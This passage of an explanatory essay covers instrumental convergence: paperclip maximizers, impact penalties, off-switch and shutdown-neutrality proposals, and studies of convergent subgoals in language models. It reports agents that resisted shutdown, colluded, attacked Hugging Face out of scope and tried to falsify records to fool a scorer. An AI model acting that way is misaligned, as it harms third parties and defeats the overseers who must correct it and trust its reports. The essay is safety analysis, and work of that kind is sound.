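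One commenter objects that players in a prisoner's dilemma can't normally observe each other's choices, so the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma if people can't check what the AI will do. This is correct, but it doesn't show that people and the AI would cooperate. Cooperation made sense for the two similar players because each could predict the other, and people can't yet predict a superintelligence in this way.

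Another commenter describes how AIs could bargain with each other instead of with people. Suppose people demand half the universe in exchange for releasing a paperclip maximizer, and the next lab is about to build a staple maximizer. If the two AIs can predict each other, the paperclip maximizer could refuse the people's terms and stay confined, on the understanding that the staple maximizer will turn 75% of the universe into paperclips after its own release. That is more than the 50% the paperclip maximizer would get from people, and the staple maximizer gets 25% instead of almost nothing.

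A critic in the same discussion agrees that people wouldn't get a large share but thinks Soares hasn't ruled out a tiny one. The critic finds it somewhat likely that AIs with bad goals would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living people want. At a gram each, a trillionth of Yudkowsky's 10⁵⁵ paperclips would have more mass than a million billion Earths. But the critic also thinks that hundreds of millions of people might die in a conflict first, and that the AI might then quickly round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

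A pure paperclip maximizer would give up even a trillionth of its resources only if it got more paperclips in return. Soares thinks it might keep scans of human brains to sell to aliens, who might then give those people somewhere to live. He attributes this to the aliens' kindness rather than to the machine's decision theory.

A commenter suggests that the buyers could be human. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches, so there may be branches where humanity built a good superintelligence. The people there could make some paperclips in return for a paperclip maximizer sparing the people in its own branch. Neither side could contact the other, so each would have to predict what the other would do.

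Soares doubts that this would be worth the trouble, because the survivors could spend the same resources on themselves and would have to work out which of many possible goals had won in the other branches. In his example, humanity survives in 1% of branches, while 1% go to paperclips, 1% to giant gold obelisks, and so on. Another commenter replies that extra resources are worth very little to people who already have almost everything they want.

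With Soares's figures, the survivors seem to have enough to trade. If each of 99 other goals won in 1% of branches, and every winner asked for one planet's worth of its favourite product in return for sparing one planet, the survivors would owe 99 planets' worth of goods out of everything they could reach. It would be harder to identify the 99 goals and predict which of those superintelligences would keep their side of the bargain. Soares allows that survivors might secure an asteroid for people in many branches this way, but he thinks it "looks pretty dicey".

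## Which goals would not lead to unlimited acquisition?

Arbital makes an exception to unlimited acquisition for an agent whose goals are all limited and whose utility function also penalizes large effects on the world (an "impact penalty"). Yudkowsky suggests that developers might build "Task AGIs" this way (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can handle most kinds of problems).

A penalty alone does little to restrain an open-ended goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer gains 1 for each clip and loses 0.1 for the disturbance that making it causes. It still gains 0.9 per clip overall, so it has as much reason to expand as before. If the loss were 1.1, it would make no clips at all. A penalty that grows faster than the number of clips can make the machine stop after making a limited number. With a penalty of n²/2,000,000 for n clips, it stops at a million, because the added penalty for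 another clip would cancel the gain. But if the programmer sets this penalty ten times too low, the machine makes ten million clips, and if it is a billion times too low, the machine makes 10¹⁵.

A limited goal by itself can fail because a maximizer is never quite sure that it has succeeded.

### Three ways to want a button pressed

The original button-presser has the goal of keeping its button down for as long as possible. Suppose another machine only has to keep its button down from nine in the morning until five in the afternoon. It is still a maximizer, so it picks the plan with the highest probability of success. If a brick on the button gives it a 99.9% chance and adding an armed guard raises that to 99.99%, it hires the guard, and it would also build a bunker if that raised the probability further.

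The deadline makes distant resources, such as other stars, useless to the machine. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so nothing the machine sent much further than that could come back in time to help. But every power station on Earth might still be useful to it. It might also keep going after five, in case its clock is fast and the deadline hasn't passed.

If the machine only needs a 99% chance that the button stays pressed until five, a brick on the button is enough. A guard would raise the probability, but this machine doesn't prefer 99.99% to 99.9%.

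| Goal | Do extra resources help? |
|---|---|
| Pressed for as long as possible | Yes, whenever they delay the button's failure |
| Pressed until five, as probably as possible | Yes, if they arrive in time to reduce the risk |
| Pressed until five, with 99% being enough | Only until the chance reaches 99% |

Whether the machine stops depends largely on how the programmers write the 99% goal. If the machine only needs its own estimate to reach 99%, it can stop at the brick, but it would stop too soon if its estimate were too high. If they tell it to make as sure as possible that the estimate is right, it again has something to maximize and will seek more bricks to test.

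### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom gives a similar example in a footnote to his 2012 paper. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them, uses spare resources to verify that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then runs more tests. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the same problem with a target of a million clips. A reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the clips again has a higher expected utility than halting.

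Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check finds and corrects 90% of the remaining mistakes. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. Recounting would soon become less effective than this, because a faulty camera makes the same error every time. The agent would then want new cameras, and perhaps a laboratory to test them. If the goal also required the clips to last, the agent would want guards to protect them.

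In Bostrom's argument, the agent keeps testing only if testing has no relevant downside for it and no other action has a higher expected utility, a condition that retellings sometimes omit. Even a tiny downside would end the process. If success is worth 1 and each check lowers the agent's utility by a millionth, it runs four checks and stops, because the fifth would add only 0.0000009.

A penalty works much better with a limited goal because the gains from checking shrink quickly, so even a badly set penalty soon outweighs them. If the programmers set the penalty ten times too low, the agent would run five checks instead of four. The same mistake with the open-ended goal produced nine million extra paperclips.

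### Good enough

The machine that settles for 99% is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. A satisficer whose goal is a 95% chance of 32 paperclips can bend some wire by hand and then stop.

But a satisficing agent could also take over a steelworks, since that plan passes the 95% test too. What the agent does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it thinks of, it will probably bend the wire. If it picks at random from all acceptable plans, it may well pick something elaborate, because there are far more ways to make 32 paperclips with a steelworks than without one.

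A satisficer might even build a maximizer. If it can easily write a program that makes as many paperclips as possible, running that program is a reliable way to get 32 of them, and a pure satisficer has no reason to avoid making more. An impact penalty would give it a reason to use the wire instead.

### Impatience, prohibitions and penalties

Strong discounting can make interstellar probes not worth sending, and it can also make an agent less concerned about its own survival. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study an agent that can shut down or carry on in a new situation. They show that if shutdown is best under some reward function, it is no longer best once the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. As Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, this result requires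 that the agent not discount future rewards too heavily.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at the next step and nothing afterwards if it shuts down, but gets 1 at every step from the third onwards if it carries on. If it multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step it has to wait, shutting down is worth γ and carrying on is worth γ³/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the values are 0.9 and 7.29, so the agent carries on. When γ is 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.25, so it shuts down.

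An impatient agent could still seize resources quickly. If it values a paperclip half as much for each day of delay, it won't wait for a probe to reach another star, but it may take all the steel it can reach today. It would also care very little about the harm it does next month, and it would be useless for any task that takes years.

A designer could instead forbid certain means. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might have a final value that requires it to abstain from some kinds of technology. Such a prohibition fully rules out whatever it covers, because no number of paperclips would justify an exception. But designers have to describe what they are forbidding. After someone rules out the agent's favourite plan, its new favourite may be the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital calls this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. For example, an agent that values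 having an off-switch may build other agents that have none. A paperclip maximizer that must not mine asteroids would presumably mine comets. Yudkowsky adds that the problem returns as the agent becomes more powerful, because it discovers plans that nobody thought to forbid.

An impact penalty is meant to avoid such lists by reducing the agent's utility for large effects of every kind. In a simple version, the agent compares the world that would follow from its plan with the world that would follow if it did nothing, and loses utility in proportion to the difference. The agent would then lose far more utility by taking apart a planet than it would gain from 32 paperclips.

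The designers still have to decide which differences count. If the penalty measures how much matter the agent moves, the agent could seize control of every computer on Earth and incur almost no penalty. Penalizing every difference would discourage ordinary good deeds. A machine that cured a patient might even let her die of something else the following week, because her death would bring the world closer to how it would have been without the cure. Some tasks are valuable because they change a great deal, but a penalty low enough to let a machine eradicate malaria would also let it make other changes on that scale.

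### Asking first

An agent might also hold back because it isn't sure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot's objective is to maximize the human's utility function, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

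Let U be the action's value to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and let switching off be worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as acting immediately (E[U]) or switching off (0). The robot loses nothing by leaving the switch alone, and it gains something if the action might be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the human never errs, and 6 − 10e if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. The robot therefore waits if the human errs less than 40% of the time. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would wait only if the human erred less than 1% of the time.

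*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what the human wants. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about what the human wants, and it may disable the switch even then.

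Thorstad argues that an artificial agent that would normally prefer to stay on may prefer to shut down once somebody asks it to. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds than leave them, but drops them when asked. An urgent request is evidence that staying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply even apart from that evidence.

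All this depends on the agent caring about what people want. A paperclip maximizer would treat a request to shut down as evidence only about paperclips, and would defer to someone only if that person knew more about making them. Even an agent that cares will defer less as it learns more about what people want. This is harmless if what it learns is correct, but if its designers gave it a mistaken idea of what counts as a human preference, more observation might only make it confident in the mistake.

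The off-switch game also doesn't directly limit acquisition. A flourishing-civilization optimizer that was unsure what people wanted might gather stars while it waited to find out, unless it thought people might object to the gathering.

### Indifference to the hour of shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that would let people switch it off even if it cared only about paperclips. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown and its length is how long that takes. The agent prefers five paperclips to four if shutdown comes at the same time either way, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, whatever they contain. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options sometimes chooses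 one and sometimes the other.

With some further assumptions about competent agents, he proves that such an agent would be neutral, meaning it would never give anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another. He compares it to a customer getting a free ice cream whose flavour is chosen by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't give the server a dollar to bias the spin.

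In his main example, people want to shut down an agent that makes paperclips. Resisting costs it one clip but makes an early shutdown much less likely:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Clips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Clips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected clips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 clips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Whether shutdown comes early or late, allowing it yields one more clip than resisting, so the neutral agent allows it.

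The argument requires that resisting shutdown leaves the agent with fewer resources for its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, since resisting uses time and energy that could go into making paperclips. He describes an exception in which the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button. The agent builds there and blocks the button by accident. He recommends having several buttons in different places, so that the agent is very unlikely to block all of them by chance.

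Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose one earns money for its user and can either work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running later, it will earn another $100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works, but only a 1% chance if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But whether the agent is shut down early or late, stealing earns a dollar more than working would with the same shutdown time, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent would at least let people shut it down and retrain it to avoid crime.

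A harder case involves planning ahead. Suppose a coin is about to be tossed. If it lands heads, the agent will last a long time but earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent could earn a further $3, but has an 80% chance of being shut down first. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that would cut that chance to 20%. Among the futures in which the agent lasts, the share with the extra $3 would rise from one in six to four in nine. A neutral agent sees that as an improvement and builds the robot if doing so takes few enough resources. Thornley answers that the agent would no longer want to resist shutdown after the toss, so it has to bind itself beforehand, which uses resources and is likely to be noticeable.

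Thorstad objects that neutrality can make agents less useful. He describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to be neutral in small grid worlds where they collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. In grid worlds they hadn't seen in training, the agents scored about three quarters of the maximum, both on neutrality and on collecting the coins available in whatever time they had. But suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and gets 100 coins. A perfectly neutral agent extends it only half the time, so it averages 50.5.

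He compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying helps keep you out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the neutral agent makes no mistake, because it doesn't prefer the longer trajectory. That seems right, but the user probably does prefer it, so Thorstad's complaint about lost performance still applies.

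Neutrality doesn't limit how much an agent acquires either. Thornley's paperclip maker would still make as many paperclips as possible for each shutdown time, and would gather stars for as long as people left it running. The proposal keeps an off-switch working, which is valuable if people notice in time and can reach every part of the machine, but it doesn't restore anything already turned into paperclips.

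### What happens by default?

Yudkowsky argues that restraint must be deliberately engineered, and that an agent will go back to acquiring resources if the engineering fails. Critics think limited goals are normal. In Sharadin's example, a shopper wants one stick of gum, and most of what people ask for is similarly limited. Thorstad's point about agents with several goals also applies, since one of those goals could be to respect human wishes.

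The two sides are partly talking about different things. Wanting a stick of gum is a limited goal, but so is wanting 32 paperclips, and Bostrom's agent never stops checking that it has them. People stop because checking gets in the way of other things they want. Someone who has locked the front door might go back once to check, but she also wants to catch her train. A machine with a hundred ordinary goals would be restrained in the same way while it was still working on them. A superintelligence might finish all hundred within hours and have nothing left to do but make sure of them. It would then need a lasting reason to stop, such as concern for what its checking would disturb.

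Researchers also disagree about whether training would give it such a concern. To estimate how often agents would avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, no matter how that function ranks situations the agent has never met. If so, restraint in a new situation would mostly be luck. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because she has never seen one, and he thinks current AI systems generalize in much the same way, though imperfectly.

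If he is right, an agent trained on many limited tasks might stay restrained in new ones without a special mechanism for each. But it could still learn restraint only for resources on the scale it met in training, where taking too much was never easy. If an agent has learned not to rob a shop, some of that restraint probably extends to mining asteroids, but nobody owns asteroids, so the agent may not count taking them as theft.

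Some engineering mistakes would not bring back unlimited acquisition. If the penalty for checking is set ten times too low, for example, the agent makes only one extra check. But a penalty that overlooks some kind of effect is closer to no penalty at all, because a capable agent would look for plans that have only that kind of effect.

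## Do the examples describe AI systems that are really built?

Each of the four imagined machines starts with a stated goal, but language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, do not. Developers train a large network to predict text and then reward it for answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. They never write a utility function into it, so if the system ends up with anything like a terminal goal, they have to work out afterwards what that goal is.

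### Two readings of the paperclip example

In the better-known reading of the paperclip example, people ask a machine for paperclips and get far too many. The machine has the goal they gave it, but they chose a bad one. Alignment researchers call this an outer alignment failure. In the other reading, developers train a system to do something useful, and it ends up with a worthless goal that nobody asked for. This is an inner alignment failure. For example, if a father pays his daughter for every book she finishes, she may choose the thinnest books in the library, which is an outer failure. If she came to love turning pages for its own sake, that would be an inner failure.

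LessWrong reports that many people assumed the first reading was intended, but that Yudkowsky has since said he meant the second. His 2003 message mentions paperclips without explaining them, so it fits either reading. Bostrom's example, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, is closer to the first. LessWrong now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips, so the name no longer suggests that somebody wanted paperclips.

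Yudkowsky's squiggles could also be giant mechanical clocks without changing his point, provided the clocks were just as worthless. He expects the products to be small because a machine that scores one point per item scores highest by making each item as small as the definition allows.

In July 2024, Richard Ngo presented, without endorsing, an argument that accidental goals would be very simple. As a mind becomes more intelligent, it explains more with fewer ideas, as Newton did when he explained falling apples and the Moon's orbit with one law. Goals are also made of ideas, so the same process might simplify them. The simplest goal that covers the whole universe is to maximize the number of copies of one small thing, such as a squiggle, so an extremely intelligent system might end up with that goal.

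It is doubtful that compressing a goal would mean losing most of it. A novel can be compressed into a smaller file and recovered word for word, and a superintelligence could store a complicated goal just as efficiently. It would also have a reason to keep the whole goal, just as a paperclip maximizer has a reason to keep wanting paperclips. Ngo's argument is stronger early in training, before the system can foresee or resist changes to its goals.

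When someone asked Yudkowsky how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to value mainly tiny squiggles, he suggested odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. He said he had never considered the question before that day and that the figure might be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Changing the odds by two orders of magnitude gives a probability anywhere from 0.3% to 97%, a range too wide to be much of a forecast. He also said it wouldn't shock him if the goals were far more complicated than human ones.

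Once a system has its goal, it behaves the same way under either reading, so the difference didn't matter when comparing the four machines. But the two readings call for different precautions. Wording orders more carefully helps with the first kind of failure but does little about the second, because the system's real goal there isn't the one stated in the orders.

### One goal or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things, because success takes persistence and planning. What it would want is harder to predict. For example, evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

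In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objects that arguments that AI will inevitably seek power assume a system fixed on a single narrow goal. The models his company studies seem psychologically much more complicated, he says. He doesn't conclude that they are safe, because a complicated system can also go badly wrong.

A mixture of goals wouldn't necessarily restrain a superintelligence, since it might quickly finish the limited goals and put its remaining resources toward any open-ended one. But this assumes that the system pursues its goals steadily, which real models may not do.

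Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They wanted to know whether models fail like someone pursuing the wrong goal or like someone who isn't consistently pursuing anything. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. If the right answer is C, a model that always answers B has only bias, while one that switches between A, B and D has a lot of variance. The term "error-incoherence" refers to variance's share of the total error.

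Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Hard questions tend to involve longer reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, both succeeded about equally often, but the errors in the longer attempts were less consistent. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

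Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend is noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

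This is evidence against picturing current models as small paperclip maximizers. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as answers become more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.05 of each. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, although the variance halves.

The experiments also used tasks whose targets mostly matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues distinguish bias that comes from a model missing its training objective from bias that comes from the objective itself being wrong. They worry that the second kind would dominate in very capable models with badly chosen objectives, which would behave more like the machine in the first reading.

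Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They think an agent acting in the world could rarely do this, because it can't undo a step and try again. A group of agents that checked one another's work might reduce variance in a similar way, but would still make any mistake they all shared.

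### Testing models for convergent subgoals

A more direct test is to describe a situation in which avoiding shutdown or gaining access would be useful and see what a model writes. For *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a set of such tasks covering deception, hacking, self-copying, evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. In one case, a model meant to make money turned to copying itself. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, would encourage such reasoning more than training based on human feedback.

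Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 tasks to 16 of the copies that its developers had saved along the way and released. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained convergent reasoning.

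| Stage of training | Positive responses out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, while the model was learning from preference pairs, although Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in reinforcement learning and a later fall. The peak at step 200 may be noise, since the saved copies on either side of it scored 34.2% and 38.2%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses at the peak, which is little better than tossing a coin.

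The fall has better support. Between the first stage and the last, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell, from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last.

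So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more likely to express these subgoals. But a mathematics problem with one checkable answer is a limited goal, and a model usually gains nothing by acquiring resources while solving it. A fairer test of He and colleagues' suspicion would follow a model through training on long, open-ended tasks. Alparslan and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (fragments of words), so a model that reasoned for longer might have been stopped before it expressed a subgoal the judge would count.

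They warn that a positive response shows that the reasoning appeared in the text, but not that the model has a corresponding inner goal. This is a particular problem when the prompt supplies the goal. Suppose a tester tells a model that nothing matters except paperclips, and it writes a plan for seizing a steelworks. It may have adopted the goal and worked out the means, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of story and continued it, much as an actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone.

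A forceful prompt can still show that a model can work out what a paperclip maximizer would do, and what the model might do for a user who gave it such an order. But it tests only the first reading of the paperclip example, and can't show whether training has left the model with a goal that nobody asked for.

The tone of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the OLMo results. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the tasks as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral, and noted which ones mentioned a social benefit or presented people as an obstacle. Together, these features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Every copy of the model saw the same prompts, so the wording could explain a difference between copies only if training changed how the model reacted to it.

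A more informative test would leave the subgoal out of the prompt and vary whether it is useful. For example, researchers could give an agent an ordinary task and leave a stranger's password where it can find it, with the password helping in only half the trials. An agent that reasons from ends to means should take the password mainly when it helps, while one that had come to value access for its own sake would take it either way.

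### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran something like the first half of that experiment. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents (language models that can run commands on a computer) a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

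Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, together with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and many acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was out of scope.

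OpenAI at first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already discovered how to reconstruct any flag without breaking into the practice program. The agents had also read the paper describing the exercises, and believed that an automatic scorer would inspect the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They seemed to have launched the attack mainly to understand the scorer so that they could fool it.

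OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said that the agents had a method that would have worked on every exercise within four hours, and then spent days trying to hide that they had cheated. They resembled Bostrom's machine that makes its 32 paperclips and then keeps checking them. Passing one exercise is a limited goal, but an agent that isn't sure it has passed can keep finding uses for more information and access.

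To study the motives, the investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model could give each agent several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
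| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset a practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The AI model labelled about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or earlier records. These numbers are rough. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

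Some of the behaviour looks like the reasoning of the four machines. One agent, which had given hundreds of assignments to others, hoped that Hugging Face's computers might control the practice programs. When its helpers found no connection between the two, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as if the attack had only been a means to that control. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may have run out of time. Another agent had agreed to test a new way of cheating as it submitted its own answer. It cancelled the test after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%.

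The agents also sought access and tools before they knew what they would use them for. Cotra and her co-authors report that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something worth sharing. They describe the agents as motivated to increase the group's "generic capabilities", and one agent reasoned that gaining such capabilities could be useful to its peers. This is closer to the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted than taking a particular password for a particular job would be.

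Other behaviour fits the examples less well. Several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, to give the others information. A paperclip maximizer would sacrifice itself for other paperclip maximizers because they share its goal, but each of these agents had its own exercise to pass. Some thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Others seem to have been obeying the group, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

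The group was also more coherent than Hägele and colleagues' results for single models might suggest. For example, when an agent wrongly predicted the next restart of the agents' computers, others soon showed that it was mistaken. But checking one another's work didn't correct the error they shared, and they kept trying for days to deceive a check that didn't exist.

Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that the machine learning systems of 2016 didn't seem capable enough to start showing instrumental convergence. He thought a system would first need to understand its own situation. The agents of July 2026 reasoned about their remaining budgets, how a scorer would read their records and what other agents could do for them. His remark was reasonable for 2016, but it no longer describes the most capable systems.

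### Imitation, reward or reasoning?

The agents may have been imitating their training text, which presumably includes many stories about machines that escape and conspire. Their excitement on finding one another ("OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board") sounds like fiction. Imitation could explain their tone and perhaps their loyalty to the group, but it is a less convincing explanation for several days of technical work in which they tested ideas and dropped some that failed.

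Rewarding models for finishing tasks explains more. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* contrasts early language models, which could answer questions but couldn't carry out complex tasks, with later ones that were also trained in coding, hacking and games. On this account, the later training gives a model goals at several levels: success on the current task, the kinds of action that brought success before, and capabilities that make it more successful in general. Cotra likewise said that training had made the agents very persistent, even when a task looked impossible.

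What the agents tried to hide also supports this explanation. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, although it would have revealed everything to a scorer that could read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there, so the agents may never have learned to conceal it. A planner that wanted to deceive anyone who might interfere would have been more careful. The investigators also mention that the agents may have learned from the ExploitGym paper that scorers don't usually read the reasoning.

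Instrumental reasoning is compatible with the reward explanation, since training can reward a model for reasoning well about means and ends. But training could also produce the same behaviour without such reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers add computing power to a system, which then does better. If training reinforces whatever the system did to get the extra power, the system may seek more in future without having worked out why that helps.

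He also acknowledges that some ways of developing AI might produce systems that value something useful for its own sake, as curious people value knowledge. Such a system could be harder to predict than a paperclip maximizer, because it might keep collecting passwords it had no use for.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog cautions that people have inferred "score-seeking" from the agents' behaviour, and that nobody has observed this motive directly. The commenter considers it a coherent threat that score-seeking could lead to lasting power-seeking and eventually a takeover, but doesn't think the incident established those further steps. Both points seem right. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than their actions alone, but a model's account of its own reasons may be incomplete.

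The incident also suggests that a system can be dangerous without resembling any of the four machines. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that many classic accounts of AI risk involve agents that pursue the same misaligned goal in every context. The agents in July may have pursued high scores only while somebody was scoring them. Hundreds of them still attacked the same company, because they were copies of very similar models in very similar situations.

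Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same agents solvable exercises, or by truthfully telling them that the scorer would accept any correct flag, and seeing whether they still collected credentials. The existing records allow only a partial comparison. Cotra said that nearly all the agents exchanging messages had impossible exercises, which suggests that they cheated because honest work couldn't succeed. But a few agents with solvable exercises took part too.

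The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues couldn't question or test. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
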